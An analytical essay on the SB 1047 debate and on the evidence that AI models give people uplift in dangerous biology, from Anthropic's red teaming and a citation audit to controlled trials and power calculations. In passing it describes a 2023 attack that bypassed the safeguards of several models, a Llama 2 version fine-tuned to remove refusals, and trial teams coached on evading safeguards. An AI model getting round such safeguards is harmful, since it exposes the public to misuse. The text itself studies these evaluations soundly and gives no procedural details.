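Critics often claimed that developers would have to prove or guarantee that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe. The bill then required "reasonable assurance", which under its terms did not mean full or practical certainty. Legislators later replaced the phrase with "reasonable care", an older and better understood legal standard, and Brookings thought the false claim had probably contributed to the change. On 6 September, after the amendment and the final vote, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) told Newsom that the bill was still "demanding unrealistic guarantees".

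The startup investor Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Earlier versions of SB 1047 did require developers to submit safety documents under penalty of perjury, but perjury in California requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake would not have counted. Some critics worried, more reasonably, that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the provision, and legislators removed it.

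Brookings thought the most widespread error was about who had to comply. Li wrote of "budding coders", and Representative Ro Khanna warned that the bill would punish entrepreneurs, according to Opportunity Now's *SB 1047's AI regulations will turn off innovation*. The duties applied only to developers of models above the bill's $100 million threshold, or to those who spent more than $10 million adapting such a model. Lofgren argued that the bill could still affect startups indirectly, if a large company stopped releasing models for others to build on. That is a fair argument, but it concerns how large companies might respond, not what the bill required of startups.

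The dispute over the "kill switch" was harder to settle. Li and Lofgren both said that the bill's shutdown requirement would wreck open-source AI because nobody would build on a model that its developer could turn off. Wiener replied that the bill clearly applied the requirement only to copies in the developer's own possession. Brookings found the bill less clear than that. A June amendment had limited the duty to copies under the developer's control in one passage but mentioned "a covered model" without any limit in another. The critics had found a real flaw, which legislators fixed only in the final amendments, after Wiener's letter.

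If Brookings is right about the amendments, inaccurate claims helped change the text of SB 1047. The committee analyses provide no equally specific example of a weak claim about catastrophic risk influencing legislators.

The critics' economic forecasts are no better supported. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener flatly that the bill would "hinder innovation and investment" and weaken America's lead in AI. *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, an open letter to Newsom, predicted a "downstream chilling effect" on investment and small businesses. *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), by the consulting firm Encina Advisors, is the only document that looks like an economic study. It is dated 12 August, appeared on a California Chamber of Commerce website, and concluded that "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries would close or leave the state.

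Encina's six-page document gives no evidence for its conclusion that the bill would drive companies out of California. It has no model of how firms decide where to operate, no estimate of how many would leave, and no comparison with what happened after an earlier law. Most of it describes the industry's size and value. Encina argues that companies would leave because the bill would create uncertainty, and for startups it takes this claim from an interview published by Andreessen Horowitz. It also doesn't consider Wiener's point that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, so a developer could not have avoided it by moving its head office to Texas.

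The figures are also flawed. Encina reports that the state's revenue from capital gains taxes rose from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion in ten years, and calls that a 32% increase when it is about 132%. It cites 111,259 jobs and $24 billion in wages to show what the state might lose, but those are the totals for an official category that covers research in the physical, engineering and life sciences, except nanotechnology and biotechnology. The category includes OpenAI and Anthropic, but also a great deal of work unrelated to AI.

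For large companies, Encina cited a different kind of evidence, a 2023 experiment in which researchers found an attack that got past the safeguards of several leading models, including ChatGPT and Claude. Encina reasoned that developers might therefore be unable to affirm that a model posed no unreasonable risk. This may well be true, but it is also one of the better arguments for worrying about the models, and Encina used it only to show that the law would be a burden.

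Lofgren wrote that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California. As an example, she pointed out that Meta had recently decided not to release some advanced models in Europe because of the rules there. The decision shows that a company will sometimes withhold a product, though not that it will relocate. Wiener replied that people had made the same prediction about California's privacy law and others, and that it had "consistently proven false", but he gave no source.

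Perhaps the weakest use of research came from an industry coalition that included NetChoice, Chamber of Progress and TechFreedom. In its letter asking for a veto, NetChoice (2024) and its partners called the bill's harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet used a model to cause mass casualties. They quoted what they called the latest independent academic research, which had concluded that language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills" and so posed no existential threat. Their footnote cites a ScienceDaily news item. Even if the research is sound, it does not address the risk the bill was largely about, which was people using models to do harm, because a model can explain a laboratory method to someone who asks without teaching itself anything.

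### What supporters conceded

Some supporters conceded some points to the critics. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, backed the bill and spent months rebutting attacks on it. But in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, he described some early objections as "helpful critiques" that pointed to potential problems in the draft, while others came from people who had misunderstood the law. Brookings described one problem as real. Under the version of 16 May, a developer could keep altering another developer's model indefinitely, and the original developer would remain liable.

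*Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the bill "pretty good and reasonable" but proposed changes and warned that much would depend on how the state carried it out.

In an online discussion that August, one supporter, annoyed with The Economist for calling belief in catastrophe "quasi-religious", conceded that some people had slightly exaggerated how soon AI might help terrorists. The same person added that it was absurd to claim to have no idea where such capabilities could be in three years. The concession fits with Wiener's and Esvelt's public statements that the models of 2024 were not yet the problem, but less well with Gandhi's letter or Wiener's statement that experts "have shown" how close the danger was.

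### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. The best-known line of his message, that a California law on AI "must be based on empirical evidence and science", supports Lofgren less clearly in context than it does alone. In the sentence before it, Newsom (2024) disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve". He accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. He also agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action".

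Newsom wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller and more specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, and that it was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not explain that phrase, but it presumably means a study of how fast models are improving and in what direction. If so, Newsom was prepared to act on a forecast as long as it was based on data, which is a less demanding standard than Ball's requirement of known facts.

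Newsom did not always meet his own standard. He offered no evidence that small models might become as dangerous as large ones or that the bill might curtail innovation. If small models did become as dangerous, that would be a reason for a broader law. He also gave no source for his statement that California was home to "32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies". Encina gives the same count, from a Forbes list of the most promising privately held AI companies. A list of private companies leaves out Google, Microsoft and Meta, so it is a poor guide to which AI companies lead the world.

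Wiener replied the same day in a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He said that "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted the bill, and that any suggestion that it lacked a basis in empirical evidence was "patently absurd". Senate staff had given Chamber of Progress the same answer in April, and both replies have the same gap, because experts can write a bill without having measured the danger it addresses.

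The rest of the press release has the same difficulty. It cites a survey in which 73% of AI researchers expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI falling into the hands of dangerous groups. It also quotes Geoffrey Hinton as saying that forty years earlier nobody, including him, would have predicted how far AI would progress. Hinton meant this as a reason to take the risks seriously, and it is a fair warning against assuming that progress will stop. It is also a reason to be careful with anyone's forecasts, including those made by the bill's supporters.

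Wiener's complaint about the timing was better founded. He said he would have welcomed Newsom's criticisms while legislators could still amend the bill. Lofgren praised the veto that day in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), repeating that any framework for AI risk "should be based on empirical data". Newsom asked a group of researchers to propose new guardrails for future legislation. According to Fortune (2024), Fei-Fei Li, whose startup had by then raised $230 million, would lead the group.

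## Company statements and policy papers on AI and biological weapons

Two of the five sources in Wiener's reply to Lofgren were company documents: the GPT-4 system card and Dario Amodei's testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. Amodei had forecast that within two to three years AI systems might supply all the knowledge a biological attacker lacks. Journalists, policy researchers and legislators repeated the forecast, although Anthropic had not published the test results behind it.

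### Anthropic's 150 hours of testing

Anthropic described the tests a day after the testimony, in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Over six months, biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours trying to get harmful biological information out of the company's model, through a private interface without the monitoring that applies to the public. If 150 hours is the experts' combined total, it equals about four weeks of full-time work by one person.

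Matsakis (2023), in *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic had hired Gryphon Scientific for the job. Gryphon's managing director, Rocco Casagrande, had taken a box of test tubes to the White House grounds that April. Wiener's Bloomberg article and Amodei's testimony therefore draw partly on the same small group of specialists.

The experts found that the model could sometimes give accurate, detailed, expert-level answers. Such answers were rare in most areas but not in all, and larger models did better. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker who otherwise had only the internet, and could make some previously impossible tasks possible. It called both effects "likely small today" but thought they were growing fairly fast and worried that they might become real dangers in two to three years.

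Anthropic was therefore claiming uplift, but in the same post it said it still wanted to run experiments comparing its models with a search engine. The experts were estimating what a less skilled person could not have found alone, and they did not report watching anyone try. They may still have had good grounds for their view, since someone who knows the literature can often tell when an answer would be hard to find.

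The post does not give the number of questions, the share of correct answers or the error rate, although Anthropic had developed quantitative tests. People less often quoted the good news it reports, which is that changes in training meaningfully reduced the harmful answers and that filters made it harder to extract a long chain of them.

### What Amodei told the Senate

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Amodei said that some steps towards a biological weapon required knowledge not available on Google or in textbooks. He said that AI systems at the time could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Based on a "straightforward extrapolation", he saw a substantial risk that AI systems would fill in all of them in two to three years "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place".

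That statement is careful, but Amodei was less careful during the hearing. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he left out the condition about guardrails when he gave the forecast aloud. Later he described the biological risks as "likely to come in 2 to 3 years". This is a stronger claim, because "likely" means a probability above 50%, and a substantial risk can be well below that. Near the end he urged the senators to have restraints in place by 2025 or 2026, and saw "maybe even some chance of 2024".

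Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, had read the written statements beforehand. In his opening remarks he called the witnesses' views "objective, fact-based", gave their timeline for the worst biological dangers as two years, and added that it might be shorter. The Washington Times (2023) reported the testimony that day as a "dire warning". Its report included the words "incompletely and unreliably" but not the condition about guardrails, which Amodei had not said aloud.

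The extrapolation was also less straightforward than it sounds. Amodei proposed measuring an AI system's power roughly by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of the chips and the efficiency of the algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips grows by a factor of two to five each year, that their speed doubles every one or two years, and that the efficiency of the algorithms grows by a factor of about two each year. Together, these figures imply growth of between about 6 and 20 times a year, or between about 30 and 8,000 times over two to three years. That range is wide, and it covers only what goes into a model. A forecast about weapons also needs a measured link between that growth and success at the missing steps, and Anthropic published only the remark that larger models did better.

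The hearing is good evidence that the claim reached legislators and that at least one of them accepted it. When Blumenthal returned to the biology tests, he asked whether a law should require testers to be real experts and not graduate students. He was asking how to copy Anthropic's method and did not ask whether it had worked. Amodei was more cautious, saying that researchers can trust a test and later find that it was misleading, "even if you had all the good intent in the world".

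The forecast's effect on what legislators did is harder to show. Blumenthal told the hearing that he now favoured a new regulatory agency, but he also talked about jobs, elections and Congress's failure to regulate social media. Matsakis noted that President Biden's executive order that October called for guardrails against using AI to engineer dangerous biological materials, and that Vice President Kamala Harris warned of "AI-formulated bioweapons" two days later. By then, Amodei's warning was one of several similar ones, including some from OpenAI and RAND.

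Anthropic later said it was striking that every safety framework from a leading AI company mentioned biological risk. Their agreement deserves some weight, because these companies compete and could have dismissed one another's fears. But Amodei had told the Senate that Anthropic was setting up a process for sharing such findings with other laboratories, so the companies did not all reach the conclusion independently.

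### The forecast since then

The period two to three years after the hearing ran from July 2025 to July 2026. Shortly before it began, Anthropic reported a small controlled study in *Strategic warning for AI risk*. Novices who used the company's latest model did somewhat better on weapons-related tasks than participants without a model, but even the best plan by someone with the model contained critical mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world. Biodefence experts who separately tested the model came to mixed conclusions.

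This was better evidence than the company had offered in 2023, because it included a control group. It supports Amodei's view that models would improve at such work, but the models available by then had not filled in all the missing pieces for the novices in the study. The absence of an AI-assisted attack would not refute the forecast either, because Amodei described what might happen without guardrails, and companies had been adding them. A fair test requires giving people a model without safeguards and comparing their work with a control group's, as later trials did on a larger scale.

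### The audit of a policy paper

In autumn 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a paper by Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) on whether developers should release the weights of very capable models. They accepted that open release had done more good than harm so far. But they argued that the risks might outweigh the benefits for some models likely to appear in the near future, and that developers should not release those models openly, at least at first. Biological weapons were one of their main examples.

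In *Propaganda or Science*, the anonymous blogger 1a3orn (2023) then checked every citation on biological risk that they could find in the paper. For each source, 1a3orn asked whether people could easily get the information elsewhere and whether a lack of it was what stopped them, the same two questions that Kapoor and colleagues asked about marginal risk a few months later. The blogger concluded that none of the sources was good evidence for restricting open models.

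Some of the citations were only background. Two were to papers about AI systems that carry out chemistry tasks. One of these systems relied on 17 tools designed by human experts, and neither paper tried to separate the danger of the language model from that of the tools. Another citation was to a statement from a meeting organised by Helena Biosecurity. The statement mostly cited official documents, such as executive orders and testimony to Congress, which show that officials were worried. Seger and colleagues also mentioned a bipartisan bill in Congress as a sign that lawmakers were taking the threat seriously. The bill would only have provided for monitoring and studying the risk, which is a sensible response to uncertainty but adds nothing to the evidence.

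The company documents were more relevant, but the paper sometimes overstated them. Seger and colleagues wrote that GPT-4 could "re-engineer known harmful biochemical compounds". The only matching passage the blogger 1a3orn could find in OpenAI's system card was about compounds that were "publicly available online", which 1a3orn took as a sign that the model added little to what was already on the internet. That reading is a little ungenerous, since OpenAI also reported that the model could identify mutations that might make a pathogen more harmful.

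The paper also described how a tester used GPT-4 to design a new molecule and order it to their house. According to 1a3orn, the tester had first connected the model to four specialised tools and written a long prompt, and the chemicals resembled a cancer drug. The example does not show whether GPT-4 made the process much easier for someone already able to set all that up.

Seger and colleagues quoted Anthropic's view that the effects were "likely small today", but elsewhere wrote that testing of Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, had "identified significant potential for biosecurity risks". A reader who saw only the second passage would not have known that Anthropic was mainly worried about later models. In *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, a response to the British government, Anthropic also cited the post, recommending it for "greater detail" on the company's research.

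The blogger 1a3orn thought Anthropic's statements were the best evidence in the set and "more than zero", but nobody outside the company could see what they were based on. 1a3orn compared relying on them to making policy because "I know a guy who said this, and he seemed pretty smart". The comparison undervalues 150 hours of work by specialists, but it is fair given how little of that work a reader could check.

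The remaining sources were research papers. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) surveys ways AI might help an attacker, and its main point about language models is that they may make existing knowledge easier to reach. It reports no experiment. 1a3orn quoted its caveats that nobody yet knew how much better language models were than search engines at teaching dangerous subjects, and that the risks were "still largely speculative". Seger and colleagues had accurately cited it only for what future models "could" do, but a citation tends to suggest that someone has tested the idea.

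### Two studies without a control group

The remaining paper, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023), did describe a test, a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three groups of students without scientific training asked chatbots how a non-expert might cause a pandemic. Within an hour the chatbots had named four possible pathogens, outlined ways to obtain them and suggested where someone without laboratory skills could get help. The researchers concluded that language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible", even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists credibly identify such agents.

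The exercise cannot support that conclusion, because no students spent the same hour with a search engine, where they might have found much the same information. The students also did no laboratory work, so the exercise did not test whether they could use what they had learned.

Despite this, the classroom study became a common source. 1a3orn found that Seger and colleagues cited it twice, and that the Helena statement and the overview paper also cited it. The Center for AI Safety cited it too, in a report on catastrophic AI risks, for the claim that chatbots could give step-by-step instructions for making deadly pathogens.

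A second study appeared while 1a3orn was writing. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes a hackathon about obtaining a historical pandemic virus. Some of the researchers worked at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The participants, who had some training in biology, asked openly malicious questions of two versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. One was the ordinary version, and the other had been further trained to remove its refusals.

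The researchers had already used public sources to list what someone would need to know, and they checked the participants' chat logs against that list. According to 1a3orn, participants found several of the items but not all. Participants could also search the web for papers the chatbots mentioned. Because the study had no group with web search alone, comparing the two versions can show what the refusals do but not what the model adds to a search engine.

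Gopal and colleagues nevertheless concluded that releasing the weights of future, more capable models "will trigger" the spread of abilities sufficient to acquire pandemic agents, however well developers safeguard the models. Their doubt about safeguards is well founded. They pointed out that people had removed the safeguards from some open-weight models within days of release, so a developer cannot count on safeguards to contain a dangerous ability once the weights are public. But an incomplete result from a 2023 model, with no control group, is weak evidence about whether future models will have that ability.

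Kevin Esvelt, whom Wiener later quoted to Lofgren, is an author of both studies. His 2024 forecast in Sacramento may still have been reasonable, but neither study had measured how much models still needed to improve.

### Open Philanthropy's money

1a3orn also looked at who had paid for the research. By the blogger's figures, Open Philanthropy had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, $500,000 to Helena, $77,000 to the overview paper's author, at least $4 million to the Center for AI Safety and at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI. The blogger put the total at tens of millions of dollars or more, although these sums come to about $11 million.

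The blogger 1a3orn offered two explanations. Open Philanthropy might have funded honest research that lacked control groups through an oversight, and policy writers might then have overstated the results. Or it might have wanted citations to support a policy it already favoured. After commenters criticised the post, 1a3orn made the ending more tentative and conceded that the truth might lie between the two.

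The grants do not show that Open Philanthropy chose the results. One commenter, who had worked for a grantee for a year and a half, could recall only one project that Open Philanthropy had asked for. Open Philanthropy had also funded the Future of Humanity Institute, and 1a3orn approvingly cited a researcher there for the view that knowledge is not the main obstacle to making biological weapons. RAND, another grantee, soon published one of the two negative studies. Another commenter preferred the simpler explanation that people in AI safety trusted colleagues on a subject outside their own field and did not read the papers closely.

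### Replies to the audit

Some readers thought 1a3orn had attacked a claim that Seger and colleagues never made. The blogger introduced their paper as an argument for banning powerful open models, but it mainly recommends assessing risks before release and withholding models that fail. In a footnote, they wrote that they "do not claim that existing models are already too risky" and made no prediction about the next generation. They asked only that developers be willing to withhold a model if its risks outweigh its benefits.

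1a3orn answered that hardly anyone could disagree with the footnote, but that it did not fit the rest of the paper. Elsewhere, Seger and colleagues called it "prudent to assume" that the next generation of AI models could make specific extreme risks real. The two statements are compatible, since people can take precautions against something without predicting that it will happen. But choosing one precaution over another requires a reason, and on biology the paper relied largely on Anthropic's unpublished findings.

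The most useful reply came from a SecureBio paper co-author, who wrote under the post that a search-engine control would have made the study much more rigorous, and that the team had discussed one beforehand and decided against it. The co-author agreed that, without it, the paper did not establish that current open models significantly increase the risk from non-experts, but stood by the claim about future models. They argued that a chatbot is more like a cheap tutor, who can explain an experiment and help when it goes wrong, than the slower library critics took it for. They asked whether the sceptics would also bet that language models would have almost no effect on drug research over the next three to ten years.

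1a3orn did not take the bet. The blogger accepted that language models might speed up laboratory work in general, as spreadsheets do, but thought this would probably be good for the world even if it helped terrorists just as much. The blogger also argued that restricting open models would achieve little, because an attacker could put innocent-sounding questions to a closed one. By this point the two sides disagreed less about whether AI would help an attacker than about whether the help would matter and what to do about it.

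The exchange also bears on the alleged double standard. 1a3orn had written that if open models sped up cures for several cancers, the benefit could outweigh even a hundred attacks like the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. The SecureBio author replied that open models were not yet doing much for cancer research, so 1a3orn was forecasting future benefits while asking for present proof of harm. They added that the relevant danger was a pandemic, which could kill far more people than anthrax letters. 1a3orn had said "if", and was arguing that policymakers should weigh benefits against harms. Still, this is a small example of a critic asking for less evidence of AI's benefits than of its risks.

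The audit had other weaknesses. 1a3orn believed that most of what the MIT students found was easy to find online, but based this on "a handful of Google searches". Like the exercise itself, those searches were not a controlled comparison. The blogger also used a single paper as a proxy for the whole field, on the grounds that many AI policy people had praised it. Another commenter noticed that the four people the post linked to were all co-authors.

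One commenter summed up the charge as a network of Open Philanthropy grantees citing one another "in service of the party line". Another rejected this summary, though they agreed that the biological research was closer to advocacy than science. They found some passages misleading but saw no vast misrepresentation, and they doubted that there was a party line. The discussion supports the second commenter. A SecureBio employee agreed that none of the papers had shown that current models increase the risk, and a co-author of the audited paper called the criticism of its biological sources valid.

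Some people on the worried side applied the claim to current models as well as future ones. When one commenter said that nobody serious thought current models were dangerous, another replied that one of the SecureBio paper's authors had just said the release of Llama 2 had harmed everyone on Earth.

### Evidence that researchers keep secret

Researchers withhold some of the missing evidence deliberately. The SecureBio employee pointed out that biosecurity researchers often know things they consider too dangerous to publish, and that their views make more sense to readers who allow for this. These information hazards are a real constraint, because a full account of how a novice could obtain a pandemic virus might well convince the sceptics but would also help a novice obtain one.

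But the same employee admitted that a researcher who has misunderstood a dangerous example is still wrong, and that secrecy keeps away the people who might notice the error. Critics spotted the missing control group in the SecureBio paper soon after it appeared, and the team issued a revised version on 1 November. 1a3orn complained that the team stated in the revision, without a supporting experiment, that extra training on virology papers had not improved the model. Outsiders could not check Anthropic's tests in the same way, because they had nothing to examine.

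Secrecy also explains only part of what was missing. Anthropic could have reported how many questions its experts asked and how often the model answered correctly without revealing any answers. If figures for one narrow topic might guide an attacker, it could have combined the figures for several topics. The SecureBio team left out most of the details about obtaining the virus but still described the experiment well enough for readers to find its main flaw. The risk of revealing dangerous information also doesn't explain the lack of a control group.

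1a3orn argued that an organisation seeking laws on the basis of secret evidence has to be beyond reproach in its reasoning and its funding. The SecureBio employee answered that democracies often legislate this way on security matters such as nuclear secrets and spying. Someone else brought up Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, a fair warning that officials with access to secret intelligence can also be badly wrong. Anthropic's evidence had the further problem that the company holding it also sold the product and had views on how the government should regulate it.

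Amodei offered a private briefing to any interested senator and said that the officials Anthropic had already briefed all found the results "disquieting". Briefings are better than nothing, but attendees hear the company's own interpretation. Reviewers with security clearance could scrutinize the results more closely if they saw the full transcripts and scoring rules and were free to publish their verdict, including any disagreement, while keeping the details secret.

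1a3orn suggested adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a study together and decide in advance which results would count for each side. Casagrande could have worked with Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed former scientists from the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes. She told Matsakis that such work depends on hands-on skill that an AI model cannot replicate, while Casagrande said the models were much more capable at science than he had expected. A trial could have tested both claims, and both researchers would have found it hard to dismiss results from a design they had approved.

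Government testing would also let officials run the same tests on several companies' models and compare the results with classified knowledge, though they would still depend on the companies for access. Anthropic wanted impartial outside bodies to do such work, and Amodei asked the senators for mandatory tests and for money for NIST to improve them. He told them that the science of testing was "in its infancy". Lofgren said almost the same a year later when she asked California to put SB 1047 aside.

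## Trials of whether AI helps people with dangerous biology

In January 2024, two research teams published studies with control groups, which the 2023 exercises had lacked. Both came out before Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047, so legislators could have read them before the first vote on it.

### The two studies of January 2024

On 25 January 2024, RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest. They asked 12 teams of three researchers to each plan a biological attack while playing a doomsday cult, a terrorist group or some other attacker. For each of four scenarios, one randomly chosen team had only the internet, and two others also had a language model. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

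Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (no discernible flaws) for biological and operational feasibility. The study combined the two scores as a geometric mean, the square root of their product, which makes sense because an attack fails if either the biology or the operation fails. A plan with 9 for biology and 1 for operations gets 3, where an ordinary average would give it 5.

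Mouton and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between biological attack plans made with and without an AI model, meaning that any difference could plausibly be due to chance. The models sometimes produced alarming text, but most of it matched what was already online. The team concluded that the models of summer 2023 could not help people plan such an attack.

Twelve teams are too few to support that conclusion. Only four of them worked without a model, and Mouton and colleagues thought that the members' skills and approach probably mattered much more than access to AI. They also did not measure how far the models were from being useful. Although every team received advice on getting round the models' safeguards, some still had requests refused, so the study does not show what an unrestricted model could have done.

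The RAND researchers quoted the House Science Committee leaders' call for "quantitative metrics, test methods, and accountability tools" when explaining their purpose. The committee had published that call six weeks earlier, along with the letter criticising RAND.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* followed on 31 January 2024. It describes a test of 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course, all working alone. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. The biologists' version of GPT-4 answered dangerous questions without refusing. Each participant did five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and the graders did not know who had used the model.

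Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and graded the answers. Rocco Casagrande co-wrote the study, so within a year of his White House demonstration he had helped run the kind of comparison that the demonstration lacked.

On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average score by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. Their completeness scores rose by 0.82 and 0.41. The model did not save time or make the answers more original. None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. This correction is standard because anyone who tests dozens of differences will find a few large ones by chance.

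The result was only narrowly negative. In a footnote, OpenAI said that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only thing tested. OpenAI also pointed out that the usual statistical rules guard against false alarms, whereas in a safety test missing a real danger may be worse. It thought GPT-4 might make experts somewhat better at finding information about biological threats, but it did not know whether an increase of that size mattered.

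The study also supported the sceptics. The team found dangerous information online more easily than it had expected, and inferred that attackers were more likely to be limited by laboratory access and expertise than by information. Neither OpenAI nor RAND had tested whether anyone could do the laboratory work.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

In a wet-lab trial, people do physical laboratory work instead of answering questions or writing plans. The largest public one when it was released in February 2026 came mainly from Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they tried to teach themselves the main steps in making a virus from its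 genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

Seventy-seven of the participants, chosen at random, could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges. Everyone had the same four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in.

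The participants came to the laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals and equipment but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could not ask anyone for help. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI. Hong and colleagues registered the trial before it began, and registered their statistical plan before they knew who was in which group. They therefore could not choose whichever measure gave the most striking result.

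The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, was 0.79. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.24 to 2.62.

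AI looked most useful for growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%. That difference was significant, but this subgroup was not a random sample. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

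People with AI tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI succeeded. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already completed the first four, so the comparisons largely count the same people.

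Since so few people had finished, the team also combined the evidence from all the tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of at least some benefit. (The main result has the same upper limit, but it comes from a different calculation.) The team devised this analysis after the results were in, so it deserves less weight than the registered one.

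The records of what people asked help explain why the models did not help more. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often produced wrong sequences and suggested wrong materials. People with AI requested their first materials sooner than people without it, and their requests were correct about as often. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which is less surprising for a skill that people usually learn by watching someone.

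As the weeks passed, people who had AI came to think it was helping them less, while people who did not have it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

The trial left out some of what a real attacker would have to do. Participants did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, but the registration and blind assessment left little room for a funder to influence the result.

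### What a null result can show

Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to succeed. They planned the trial around success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a difference that about 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect. In a separate survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that AI would raise the success rate from 12% to 27%. They overestimated how many novices would succeed without AI.

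With so few successes, a trial of this size could easily miss a real effect. A standard formula gives the approximate number of people needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it. The number 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose 6% of people succeed unaided and AI doubles that to 12%. Then

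n = 7.84 × (0.0564 + 0.1056) / 0.0036 ≈ 353

So the trial would have needed about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as it had. At 156 hours per person, that comes to roughly 110,000 hours of laboratory work.

Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit and therefore needs fewer people, about 280 in each group by the same formula. They still calculated that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which at such low success rates is close to a doubling. A negative result was therefore 64% likely if AI doubled the success rate, compared with 95% if it had no effect. This makes the result weak evidence against a doubling, leaving the odds of one at about two-thirds of what they were.

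The trial is better evidence against larger effects. It had a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 17.5%. The confidence interval excludes a tripling but includes a doubling, no effect, and a considerable reduction. Mid-2025 models therefore probably did not give novices a large advantage at this work, but they may well have given them a moderate one.

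A trial needs fewer participants if the task is easier or the effect of AI is larger. If 30% of participants could manage a task unaided, about 40 in each group would be enough to detect a doubling. A similar number would be enough on a hard task if AI raised the success rate from 6% to 30%. Small trials of hard tasks can therefore detect an AI system that makes the work easy for many people, but they will usually miss one that only slightly raises a low success rate.

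*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an even smaller trial, in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur by chance about one time in four, so the result is weak evidence that AI helped.

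After a second attempt, four people in the AI group had succeeded. The paper gives a total of three for the internet group, but one person succeeded at first and only one more did later, which makes two. Experts had also helped participants who got stuck, so even a correct count would not show what people could do alone.

Romero-Severson and colleagues called the results "consistent with skills-based uplift" and did not claim to have measured it. They think such studies should stop pursuing statistical significance and instead record in detail where people get stuck and how AI helps. While preparing their own study, for example, they noticed that an earlier version of ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Such observations are useful to developers and biosecurity researchers, but a legislator cannot use them to judge how large the uplift is.

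### Larger effects on written tasks

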